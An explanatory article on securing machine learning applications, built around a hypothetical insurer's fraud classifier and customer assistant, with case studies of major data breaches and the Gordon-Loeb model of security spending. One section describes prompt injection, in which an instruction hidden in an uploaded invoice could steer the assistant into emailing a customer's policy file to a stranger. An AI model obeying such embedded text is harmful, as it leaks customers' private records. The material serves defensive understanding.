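# Securing deployed machine learning applications, and the data breaches that show why

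## What a deployed machine learning application is made of

A machine learning application, such as a spam filter, credit scoring system or chat assistant, is software that uses a trained model to produce some of its outputs or decisions. Developers train the model by running a program that fits it to a large body of data. The result is mostly a file of numbers called weights. In everyday use, the application runs the trained model on new input to get a score, a label or text. This step is called inference. The application also needs ordinary software, with databases, servers and staff accounts, most of which would be familiar to anyone who has run a website.

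Securing a deployed machine learning application means keeping people from seeing, changing or stopping any part of it without authorization. *Security & Privacy*, a textbook chapter on machine learning systems, lists the data, models and infrastructure among the things to protect. A data breach occurs when someone sees, copies, changes or destroys data without authorization.

### One claim and one question

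A hypothetical insurer runs two of these applications. The first is a classifier that scores each incoming claim for likely fraud, and the insurer retrains it every month on 10 million records of past claims. The second is an assistant that answers customers' questions about cover. It runs on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can look up policy records and send email. Engineers call a language model with tools like these an agent.

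A policyholder whose kitchen pipe has burst claims $6,000 by filling in a web form and attaching photographs and a plumber's invoice. The form goes into the same database as everyone else's, along with names, addresses, bank details and the occasional medical report, so an attacker who wants personal records needs to attack only this first stage, data collection. Her claim will also be one of next month's training records for the classifier, so what she writes affects how it later scores other claimants. The web form is a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one.

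The next part is the training job, which is scheduled once a month to copy the 10 million records to a group of rented machines and fit a new classifier. For some hours those machines hold everybody's records in one place. They also have a lot of computing power, which attackers can sell. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning operations, cites the ShadowRay incident, in which weak authentication let attackers take over computing resources and steal data.

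The job produces a model file containing the weights. RAND, the American research organisation, wrote in 2024 that an attacker who obtained an AI company's weights would have the "crown jewels" of its work. RAND was writing about the developers of the largest models. The insurer's classifier cost far less to make, but a stolen copy would still be useful to a fraudster, who could test invented claims on it, thousands if necessary, until one scored low, without the insurer seeing any of the attempts.

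A release pipeline then puts the new file into service. This is the automated system that builds, checks, signs and publishes software, and it needs credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access) for nearly everything it touches. An attacker who controlled it could swap the classifier for one that passes every claim from a particular repair firm. Patel and colleagues describe research by IBM's X-Force security team on commercial machine learning platforms, including Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI. An intruder with valid credentials could tamper with training data there and steal both data and models.

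At inference, the application turns the claim form into a row of numbers (the amount, the days since the policy began, earlier claims, the repairer), and the classifier returns a score of 0.12. The insurer sends only claims that score above 0.7 to a human investigator, so it pays this one. A dishonest claimant wants a score below that threshold and may be able to get one by changing only the claim.

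A week later the same customer asks the assistant whether her policy also covers the warped floor. The application combines the insurer's standing instructions, her question and her policy record into one text. It sends the text to a model gateway, a server that passes the insurer's requests to one or more models and holds the keys for them. The gateway forwards it to an inference provider, an outside company that runs the language model on its customers' inputs. The provider returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that emails her the policy wording, and the application carries out that request. A thief with the gateway's key can run his own queries at the insurer's expense. An intruder inside the gateway can read every conversation that passes through it. Someone who manages to steer the assistant might have it email him another customer's policy record without breaking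 into any server.

Both applications write logs, which record the claim's score, the version of the classifier that produced it, and the text of the conversation. The insurer will need these logs if it has to reconstruct an intrusion. They also duplicate much of the personal data, so they need the same protection as the original.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of freely shared software, draws a similar sequence as a loop in *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*. The loop has nine stages, from planning through data engineering, experimentation and automated release to monitoring, and new data triggers retraining. It describes the insurer's system more accurately, because the insurer retrains its classifier at least once a month.

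### Security properties and the ordinary controls

Security engineers sort possible harms by three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the data can see it, and the insurer loses it when someone copies the claims database. Integrity means that data, software and decisions stay as authorised people made them, so a forged training record or a tampered model file violates it. Availability means that the service works when people need it, and the insurer loses it if an attacker takes over the servers for his own computations. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sorts eleven types of attack on AI systems by the same properties. Theft of the release pipeline's credentials can threaten all three, because they would let the thief read the records, replace the classifier or switch it off.

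Most of the controls that protect these properties predate machine learning applications. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by requiring a claims handler to enter a password before she opens a file. Multi-factor authentication also requires a second kind of proof, such as a code from her phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to open the database. Authorisation determines what she may do once she is in. She might be allowed to read claims in her own region but not export the whole table. Least privilege means giving each person, program or key only the access its task needs. The monthly training job needs permission to read claims but not to delete them, and the assistant should be able to look up only the policy of the customer it is talking to.

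Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. This protects a lost backup disk but does little against an intruder who has logged in as someone with the key. Patching means installing software makers' fixes for known flaws, on the training machines as well as the website. Attackers breached the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 through a flaw it had left unpatched. Network segmentation divides the insurer's machines into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that a break-in at the public web server does not give an intruder direct access to the training data. Logging records who did what and when. It doesn't stop an intruder, but without it the insurer could not tell which of its 10 million records the intruder had read.

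Specialists in AI security also start with this ordinary layer. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, guidance from an American non-profit on securing AI-enabled systems, starts from the general catalogue of controls that US federal agencies already use for their information systems. This is a sensible start, but the catalogue leaves a gap, as the fraud classifier shows. A fraudster can log in to his own account with his own second factor, fill in a form he has every right to use, and word the claim so that the classifier scores it low. The insurer then pays him even though every control in the last two paragraphs has worked as designed.

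### Three differences from other software

*Behaviour comes from data as well as code.* If the insurer had used a written rule, such as flagging any claim over $5,000 in the first thirty days of a policy, an auditor could have read it, and changing it would have required changing the program. The classifier's behaviour instead depends on weights that the training job derived from past claims. A change in those claims changes later decisions while the code stays the same, so a code review would not reveal the cause. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) similarly contrasts rule-based software, which gives predictable outputs from fixed rules, with learned models, which are hard to inspect and only as reliable as their data.

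The trouble can begin without an attacker. If investigators rescan the paperwork of every claim they look into, and the file details of those scans end up in the training set, the classifier may learn to recognise the investigators' scanner instead of fraud. Nobody investigates the claims that the classifier passes, so any fraudulent ones it misses are recorded as genuine and used to train next month's classifier. A fraudster who notices either weakness can use it.

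Repair also works differently than in ordinary software, where a programmer finds the faulty line and issues a patch. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, identified 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems, which produce text or images, and concluded that many are only partly patchable. They judged training data to carry the greatest overall risk of any component. That ranking comes from a theoretical analysis of generative systems, not from measuring how often training data goes wrong, but it gives the insurer reason to examine its claims data closely.

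Most programs are unchanged by the records they process, but a model can retain traces of its training data in its weights. *Security & Privacy* gives the example of a language model trained on medical transcripts that later reproduces snippets of a patient's conversation to an ordinary user. The chapter classes this as a privacy failure because no attacker took part. A fraud classifier that returns only a score reveals much less, but someone who queries it carefully may still learn whether a given person's claim was among the 10 million used to train it.

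The insurer should therefore guard the model file roughly as it guards the records. The model also makes deletion harder. If a former customer has a legal right to erasure, removing her row from the database doesn't change the current classifier. The reliable remedy is generally to retrain from scratch without her data, which is often too expensive. This insurer already retrains every month, which is enough if each run starts from scratch and someone deletes the old model files.

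*A language model receives instructions and data in the same channel.* This affects the assistant but not the classifier, which takes numbers in fixed positions. Databases once had a comparable problem. An attacker could type a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form, and a carelessly written program would run it. The solution was parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database then cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

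Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. The insurer's instructions, the customer's question and the text of any document she uploads all arrive as one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. If a repair firm's invoice includes a sentence telling the assistant to forward the policy file to some address, the model may do so. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reviews attempts to mark the data as data or to train models to prioritise the real instructions. The centre says these methods add a distinction to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a stranger can trick into using its powers. The important decision for the insurer is therefore which records the assistant can open and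 whom it can email.

### Security as a matter of design

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a US research group, made an early attempt to work all this out at the design stage. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) thought the field was repeating the early history of software security, when people found a bug, publicised it, patched it and waited for the next. They wanted engineers to look for weaknesses before a system was built. Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* noted that most earlier work had gone into defending systems already in operation.

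The group divided a generic system into nine components (raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm, outputs) and asked what could go wrong with each. They identified 78 risks and picked out ten as the most serious. Some of the ten are attacks. Others, such as results that nobody can reproduce, are bad engineering, which the group included because it holds that no fragile system can be secure. The insurer's classifier fits the scheme fairly well. Old claims are the raw data, the program that turns forms into rows of numbers is dataset assembly, and the fraud score is the output. The gateway, the stored keys and the assistant's email tool have no component of their own, so the insurer would have to add them.

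In January 2024 BIML adapted its 2020 analysis to language models and counted 81 risks. McGraw, presenting the results that year, placed 23 of them inside the "black box" of the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which others build. A company like the insurer, which reaches its language model through a provider, can do little about those 23 except limit what the model can access. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers developers safeguards for each phase of a system's life. Its chapter on threats takes its categories from BIML's 2019 list of attacks, which is older and narrower than the 2020 analysis. Others take a similar approach but don't appear to draw on BIML. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, argue that studies of the model alone miss the system around it, so they model a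 whole healthcare application and trace attacks through it in several steps.

None of these lists measures how secure a given application is, and the institute now doubts that anything can. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998 and advises companies to rely on sound processes for building and checking systems, because benchmark scores do not measure security. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the paper in *On AI Security* (2026). If the paper is right, the insurer could choose the language model with the best security score and still not know whether its assistant will email one customer's policy to another.

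## Six corporate breaches and the failures behind them

Because security scores are an uncertain guide, the insurer can learn more from companies that have already lost their customers' data. After a large breach, official investigators can demand logs and documents and question staff, and some publish their findings. Six breaches between 2013 and 2024 have become standard cases largely for that reason. The fullest public record is of the breach at Equifax, the credit bureau with the unpatched flaw.

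### Equifax, step by step

Equifax collects information from lenders about people's debts and payments and sells it in credit reports. Anyone who found a mistake in a report could upload evidence, such as a utility bill, to a website called the online dispute portal. Like the insurer's claim form, the portal took files from strangers and was connected to databases of personal records.

The portal ran on Apache Struts, free software for building websites. In March 2017 a flaw in Struts became public that let outsiders run commands on any server with the affected version. According to the timeline in *Equifax Data Breach* (2021), from Harvard's Belfer Center, the Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax on 8 March, the day after the flaw became public. On 9 March the company's security team emailed staff, telling everyone who ran Struts to install the patch.

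Intruders were nearly as quick, and on 10 March someone scanned Equifax's systems, found the portal and used ready-made attack software to check that it would run their commands. They took no data that day, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO worked from Equifax's documents, an analysis by Equifax's security consultant and interviews with Equifax officials. It did not test the company's controls itself, so its account depends heavily on what Equifax disclosed.

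Nobody patched the portal. The House Oversight Committee majority staff's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018) found that the alert went to more than 400 people with an order to patch within 48 hours. According to GAO, the recipient list was out of date, and the people responsible for patching the portal never got the message. An inventory of what software each server runs and who currently maintains it would have helped most. With one, the security team could have sent the order to the right administrator and checked a day or two later whether the patch had been installed.

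Equifax had a second chance to find the flaw about a week after it became public, when it scanned its network for vulnerable servers, but the scan missed the portal. An inventory would have helped again, because it would have shown that the portal ran an old version of Struts and given Equifax an independent way to check the scan's clean result.

The theft began on 13 May, more than two months after the warning. GAO treats it as a separate incident from the March intrusion. If that is right, a patch installed as late as early May would have closed the route the thieves used, unless the March intruders had left another way in.

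From the portal, the attackers could reach the three databases that served it. They queried for more and found a file store containing personal data and unencrypted usernames and passwords. Those credentials opened another 48 databases unrelated to disputes. Encrypting the passwords, with the key stored where the portal could not reach it, would have made the discovery much less useful. Network segmentation would have been a stronger defense because it would have kept the attackers out of the 48 databases even with the right passwords, though it would not have protected the three that the portal needed.

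The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, an average of nearly 120 a day. According to the House Oversight Committee, they found personal data 265 times, or in roughly 3 per cent of queries, so they were mostly searching databases whose contents they did not know. Equifax did not limit how often someone could query a database, and GAO notes that 9,000 queries was far more than normal operations would need. A limit would have slowed the search, and an alarm attached to it might have exposed the attackers. But a patient thief can stay below a limit, so it would have done more to delay the theft than to prevent it.

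The attackers then sent the data out in small portions over ordinary encrypted web connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but it needed a valid digital certificate, a file that proves a machine's identity and expires on a fixed date. The certificate had expired, and the device let all encrypted traffic through uninspected during the theft. The two investigations disagree about when the certificate expired. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's summary, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), says the company failed to renew it for 19 months.

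The committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Automatic renewal would have prevented most of these lapses. An alarm that sounds when an inspection device stops inspecting would have caught the rest, and would also detect faults unrelated to certificates.

The evidence for how much this control mattered is unusually good. On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks replaced the expired certificate. Inspection resumed, and he recognised signs of an intrusion, including system commands that were not part of normal operations. The attackers had been active for about 76 days. If the device had been running in May and someone had looked at what it flagged, Equifax might have caught them within days.

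Equifax blocked several of the internet addresses that the commands came from, saw more suspicious activity the next day and took the portal offline. Because the attackers had not erased the logs, investigators could rebuild the sequence of commands and rerun the queries on a separate system to see which had returned data and about whom.

The House committee called the breach "entirely preventable". The record mostly supports that judgment, though it is easier to make in hindsight. Of the controls above, only the patch would have kept the attackers out of the portal; the others would have reduced what they could reach or how long they stayed. The Belfer Center recounts that the US Justice Department indicted four members of the Chinese military for the breach in February 2020. Attackers with a military's resources might have found another way in, in which case separated databases and a working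 inspection device would have been needed to limit the damage.

### How many people, and what Equifax paid

Published totals for the Equifax breach run from 143 million to 148 million Americans. Most of the difference comes from two corrections.

Equifax first announced on 7 September 2017 that the breach affected 143 million people. Many of the stolen records were incomplete, so the company had matched names and Social Security numbers against its own files to identify the people in them. It then found that one of the attackers' queries, which it had believed returned nothing, had exposed about 2.5 million more people. On 2 October it raised the total to 145.5 million.

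On 1 March 2018, Equifax made its second correction, identifying 2.4 million more people whose names and partial driver's licence details had been stolen. Equifax had missed them in its first analysis because it searched mainly by Social Security number, and these people's numbers were not stored with their licence details. Axios' *Equifax announces 2.4 million more Americans affected in breach* (2018) added them to the previous total to get 147.9 million, which others round to 148 million.

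That sum may be slightly too high. The blogger Dissent (2018), in *Equifax discovers another 2.4 million customers hit by data breach*, reproduced the press release in which Equifax described the 2.4 million as people outside the group it had already identified. Equifax officials later told GAO that some of them were in the earlier total, and by August 2018 the company had not worked out how many, so GAO says "at least 145.5 million". It is safest to say that the breach exposed between 145.5 and 147.9 million Americans, and nearly a million people elsewhere.

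The stolen data also varied from person to person, but consisted mainly of names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and driver's licence numbers. The thieves also took about 209,000 credit card numbers, and dispute documents with personal details of about 182,000 people. The theft of those documents is a warning to an insurer that stores plumbers' invoices and medical reports with its claims.

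In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and 50 states and territories (FTC, 2019). The CFPB's case page, *Equifax, Inc*, lists up to $425 million in relief for consumers and a $100 million civil penalty. Even the maximum comes to less than $5 for each person in the breach. Someone who had spent time recovering from identity theft could claim $25 an hour for up to 20 hours.

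Equifax also lost some business when the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, suspended work under a short-term identity-checking contract worth $7.25 million. Equifax had not directly warned the federal agencies that relied on it before announcing the breach publicly, because their contracts required notice only of breaches in the systems that served them. The insurer's contract with its inference provider could easily have the same gap.

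### Five other breaches

Unlike Equifax, the American retailer Target had working alarms. In November 2013 attackers entered its network with a login stolen from a small heating and refrigeration contractor, then installed software on the checkout terminals that copied card numbers as customers paid. A staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee, published in March 2014, concluded that Target had failed to isolate its most sensitive systems from the areas a supplier could reach. It also found that Target had not acted on automated warnings on 30 November and 2 December, around the time the thieves began moving card data out. Target learned of the theft when the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December, about a month after the attackers got in. They had taken about 40 million card numbers and the contact details of up to 70 million customers. In 2017 Target agreed to pay $18.5 million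 to 47 states and the District of Columbia. It had also settled with customers for $10 million, and its annual report put the total expense at $292 million before insurance. Like Equifax, Target lacked segmentation, but it also needed someone responsible for investigating alerts and authorized to cut a connection.

Yahoo suffered two data thefts that became public only years later. In 2013 attackers took data on all 3 billion of its user accounts. Yahoo said in 2016 that it had been unable to identify the intrusion behind that theft, so outsiders cannot tell which control would have stopped it. In 2014 a different group stole data on at least 500 million accounts, including a backup copy of the user database. US prosecutors later charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers, and an FBI agent on the case said the attackers probably got in through a phishing email. Yahoo's security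 team knew of the 2014 theft within days, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company told the public almost two years later, in September 2016. It learned of the 2013 theft only in late 2016, when law enforcement gave it a sample of the stolen data, and it first put the number of accounts at 1 billion. The commission fined Yahoo's successor company $35 million for misleading investors, and users received a settlement of $117.5 million. Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's internet business, cut its price by $350 million. The clearest missing control in 2014 was a procedure for sending the security team's findings to the people responsible for disclosure and requiring them to decide whether to disclose. In many places, deadlines for notifying regulators and customers now force that decision.

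Capital One, an American bank, kept its customers' data on servers rented from Amazon. In March 2019 a former Amazon employee found a misconfigured firewall in front of one of the bank's applications and used it to obtain the firewall's own temporary credentials. According to the prosecutors' complaint, those credentials could be used to list more than 700 storage folders and copy data out of them. Filtering web traffic, which is what a firewall does, does not obviously require access to credit card applications. Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires, would have left the intruder with little to steal. Encryption did not help because, according to the bank, the same access also allowed the intruder to decrypt the data. Capital One found out in July, when an outsider emailed that its data appeared to be on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The theft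 affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020, citing weak risk assessment before it moved to the cloud. The bank later settled with customers for $190 million.

The SolarWinds attackers reached their victims through a software update. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Intruders whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence broke into the build stage of the company's release pipeline and planted a tool that swapped in a malicious file while Orion was being assembled. The programmers' copy of the code looked clean, and SolarWinds signed the finished update as genuine. The company's investigators never determined how the intruders first got in, but they traced test changes to the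 autumn of 2019. Customers began receiving the malicious version in March 2020, and the security firm FireEye discovered it that December while investigating a theft from its own network. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the White House said the attackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Rebuilding the program on an independent system and comparing the results could have revealed the extra code. SolarWinds paid investors $26 million to settle a lawsuit. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, lost most of the case and dropped the rest in November 2025. Attackers have since put malicious code into releases of LiteLLM, a freely available model gateway.

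The thefts from Snowflake's customers in 2024 needed much less skill. Snowflake stores and analyses other companies' data, and an insurer might keep its 10 million claims records on a service like it. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated with Snowflake, found that the thieves logged in with passwords that malicious software had copied from infected computers. Some of these computers belonged to contractors who also used them for games and pirated software. Some of the passwords had been stolen as early as 2020 and still worked. The accounts did not require multi-factor authentication, and Snowflake had let each customer decide whether to require it. Mandiant dated the first known access to April 2024 and warned Snowflake of a wider campaign in May. The two firms notified about 165 organisations that might be exposed. One was the telephone company AT&T, which lost call and text records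 of nearly all its mobile customers and agreed in 2025 to a settlement that set aside $28 million for them. Snowflake said it had found no breach of its own platform.

### The same failures at the insurer

None of the six breaches began with an attack on a model. Where investigators established how the attackers got in, it was through an unpatched website, a supplier's login, a misconfigured firewall or a stolen password. The insurer could therefore lose all 10 million records without an attacker ever querying the classifier. The cases are not evidence that attacks on models are rare, because they became well known for large-scale theft of records or entry into networks. A claimant who words his form to get past a fraud classifier leaves no break-in to investigate.

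| Breach | What failed | Where it could recur at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | The patch order missed the portal's administrators | The claim form's web software, or a code library on the rented training machines that nobody has clear responsibility for updating |
| Equifax | Readable passwords opened unrelated databases | A training script that contains the password to the claims database |
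| Equifax | Traffic inspection stopped and nobody noticed | Monitoring of data that leaves the training machines or the model gateway |
| Target | A supplier's login led to sensitive systems, and staff did not act on alerts | A repair firm's account on the claims system, or an alert that the assistant is sending unusual emails |
| Yahoo | Thieves copied a backup, and the company disclosed the theft late | Old copies of the training data, or conversation logs that the insurer's breach plan does not cover |
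| Capital One | A firewall's credentials could read far more than it needed | The cloud permissions of the training job, or the assistant's access to policy records |
| SolarWinds | Attackers altered the product while the company was building it | The release pipeline that packages and signs each month's classifier |
| Snowflake's customers | Old stolen passwords worked without a second factor | A data scientist's account on an outside storage service, or an administrator's account with the inference provider |

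## What breaches changed in organisations, and how much to spend on security

Economists have compared companies that suffered a breach with similar ones that did not. They find that companies do change after a breach, but usually by less than people suggest when they say that cases like Equifax and Target made companies take security seriously. Some of the changes have little to do with security.

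### How companies react

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared US job advertisements from 1,435 organisations that had announced a breach with those from about 88,000 that had not, from six months before the announcement to six months after. A breach raised the chance that an organisation advertised a security-related job in a given month by 2.1 percentage points, and the chance that it advertised for lawyers or public relations staff by the same amount. The effect on security jobs was larger after thefts of digital data, at 3.6 points, and there was no effect after losses of laptops or paper files.

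Companies also leaned more towards security staff in their job advertisements when a breach drew heavy news coverage and many online searches. The six breaches in the previous section were among the most publicised ever, so the reaction of those companies is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm does after an ordinary breach. Six months is also too short to show whether companies kept the new posts in their next budget, and the advertisements don't show whether anyone was hired.

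*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 American organisations that in 2019 or 2020 disclosed ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. It pairs each with an unattacked organisation of similar size in the same industry, and compares the security products each had installed in 2018 and 2022. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends covering five functions, from identifying what needs protection to recovering after an attack. Between 2018 and 2022, the average number of these functions covered rose from 1.5 to 2.4 in the attacked organisations and from 1.5 to 1.9 in the others.

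The attacked group therefore gained about half a function more, and the gap was still there at least two years after most of the attacks. However, organisations that had disclosed no attack improved nearly half as much as the attacked group. The total number of products also rose faster in the attacked group, but the difference could be due to chance. Product counts are a weak measure of security. Hajizada and colleagues could not determine whether the larger suppliers that attacked firms turned to sold better products, and Target's alarms worked but did not prevent its breach.

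The evidence on how breaches affect chief executives is mixed. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) found that attacked companies strengthened their risk management and cut chief executives' bonuses. SDM's *Study Shows Cyber Attacks Have Lasting Impact on How Firms Are Run* (2019) reports that researchers at Warwick Business School found chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs after a breach, and were more likely to have higher pay several years later. Boards may punish executives at first and relent later, which would explain both findings, but this is a guess.

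Companies also spend money repairing their reputations. In *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) found that breached companies were 12 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports. For four years, they also gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more to charity each year than unaffected companies did, and their political donations rose. Staff received a pay rise only if the breach had exposed employees' records.

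The best evidence that breaches change organisations comes from companies that were not breached themselves. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that after a breach at a peer company, these companies had fewer material weaknesses (serious faults in internal controls) and were more likely to have a security expert in top management. This is an association, and fewer control weaknesses do not necessarily mean fewer breaches.

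None of these results shows that companies suffered fewer breaches after reacting to one. The nearest evidence is a 2014 study of health-care organisations by Kwon and Johnson. According to Hajizada and colleagues' summary, investing in security in advance was more effective than investing in response to a breach, and led to fewer later breaches. That is a reason for the insurer to set a security budget before it has a breach.

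### What IBM's survey can and cannot supply

To set that budget, the insurer needs to estimate what a breach would cost. The usual source is the annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, compiles and IBM (2026) sponsors and analyses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, at a mean cost of $4.99 million. About 63 per cent of that went on detection, investigation and lost business, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Breaches that took more than 200 days to find and contain cost $5.65 million on average, against $4.32 million for shorter ones. Delay probably explains some of the gap, but complicated breaches would take longer and cost more anyway.

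In the survey, 64 per cent of the breached organisations said they would spend more on security. In a follow-up in May 2026, which 456 of the 602 answered, 85 per cent said they planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. Some of these plans will not be funded.

More than 20 per cent of the organisations in IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. In IBM's 2025 report, the figures were 13 and 97 per cent. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces (27 per cent) and badly configured cloud services (also 27 per cent).

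The 92 per cent is less striking given that only 40 per cent of all the organisations IBM studied used access controls on AI models and data, so most lacked them whether or not they had an AI incident. If both percentages refer to the same controls, and exactly a fifth of the organisations had an incident, then about 31 per cent of those without controls had one, compared with 4 per cent of those with them. That difference is still large, but it doesn't prove that missing controls caused the incidents. A company that neglects access to its models probably neglects other things, and people are quick to call a control inadequate once someone has got past it. The same caution applies to the saving of almost $2 million that IBM, which sells security software, reports for companies that use AI and automation in their defences.

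The survey also does not show how likely a breach is, because every organisation in it had suffered one. The 20 per cent is the share of breached organisations that reported an attack on AI, and the share among all companies could be much lower.

The average cost of $4.99 million is probably too low for a theft of this insurer's whole database. The breaches in the study involved between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The insurer holds 10 million, nearly 87 times as many as the largest breach involved. The average will still serve for a worked example.

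### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard way to turn such a figure into a budget comes from two researchers at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one body of information, such as a customer list. Their model needs the probability of a breach without further spending, *v*, and the loss if one happens, *L*. The expected loss is *v* times *L*. Spending an amount *z* on security lowers the probability, and one of the curves they studied has this simple form:

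remaining probability = *v* / (*az* + 1)

Here *a* measures how effective each dollar is. Each dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. Strictly, Gordon and Loeb define *v* as the chance that an attack succeeds and multiply the loss by the chance that anyone attacks. The example treats an attack as certain because the insurer's web form is open to the whole internet.

Suppose that *v* is 0.2, *L* is $4.99 million and *a* is 0.00001 per dollar. The 0.2 is an assumption and has nothing to do with IBM's 20 per cent. The insurer starts with an expected loss of $998,000. Its first $100,000 of spending halves the probability of a breach and so saves $499,000. A second $100,000 saves another $166,000 or so. A third would save only about $83,000, less than it costs. The insurer should stop at the point where one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which is:

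*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a* = (√9.98 − 1) / 0.00001 ≈ $216,000

At that level of spending, the chance of a breach is about 6 per cent and the remaining expected loss is $316,000. Spending and expected loss together come to $532,000, a little over half of what the insurer faced at the start. Spending more would lower the chance of a breach further, but on these assumptions it would cost more than it saved.

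The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as changing one at a time shows.

| Assumption | Best spending | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $216,000 | 22% |
| The chance of a breach is 10 per cent | $123,000 | 25% |
| A breach costs twice as much | $347,000 | 17% |
| The first $10,000 halves the chance | $90,000 | 9% |
| Halving the chance takes $500,000 | $206,000 | 21% |
| Halving the chance takes $1 million | Nothing | 0% |

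The best budget falls when security is very effective, because the insurer soon has little risk left to remove, and it falls to zero when security is very ineffective. The insurer has no good way of knowing where it stands between these extremes, because IBM's survey gives neither *v* nor *a*, and Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. The formula is most useful for making people state their assumptions. A manager who asks for $500,000 can be pressed on how far it would reduce the chance of a breach, and a finance director who refuses has to defend an estimate of that reduction too.

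Gordon and Loeb also studied a second curve, on which highly exposed information is very expensive to protect. With a loss of $400,000 and the same value of *a*, spending pays only if the chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 per cent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it any useful protection costs too much. The insurer's list of repair prices might fall above the range, because hundreds of garages already hold it.

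### The 37 per cent limit

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both curves, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. In the insurer's case that is about $367,000. The curve in the worked example has a lower limit of 25 per cent. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 per cent limit held for every curve with diminishing returns.

Gordon and Loeb's limit on security spending, about 37 per cent of the expected loss, does not hold for every curve of risk against spending that meets their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a curve that meets them all and on which a finite sum removes the threat completely. The best spending on this curve can come close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition about the curve's smoothness can bring it close to 100 per cent. In that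 extreme case the curve is almost a straight line, so each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left. It is then worth paying to remove all the risk, provided the total cost is less than the expected loss.

According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), mathematicians later proved that the 37 per cent limit holds for a large class of curves. On these curves, each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Some ordinary controls may not meet this condition. Suppose the insurer has 100 staff accounts, all equally likely to be a thief's way in, and adds a second login factor to them one by one. Protecting the first account removes 1 per cent of the risk, and protecting the last removes all the risk that remains.

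Fixed costs can also push spending past the limit. If the insurer had to pay $100,000 for a security team before any control had an effect, its best total would rise from 22 to 32 per cent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-five chance of losing $5 million. A company that would go bankrupt from the larger loss should spend more than the formula gives. A proposal to spend more than 37 per cent of the expected loss may be sound, but someone should be able to explain which assumption fails.

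### Losses that fall on customers

These sums include only the insurer's own losses. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes *L* as the loss to the firm. If a policyholder spends a week sorting out a thief's use of her bank details, that week enters the calculation only if she sues, leaves or persuades a regulator to act.

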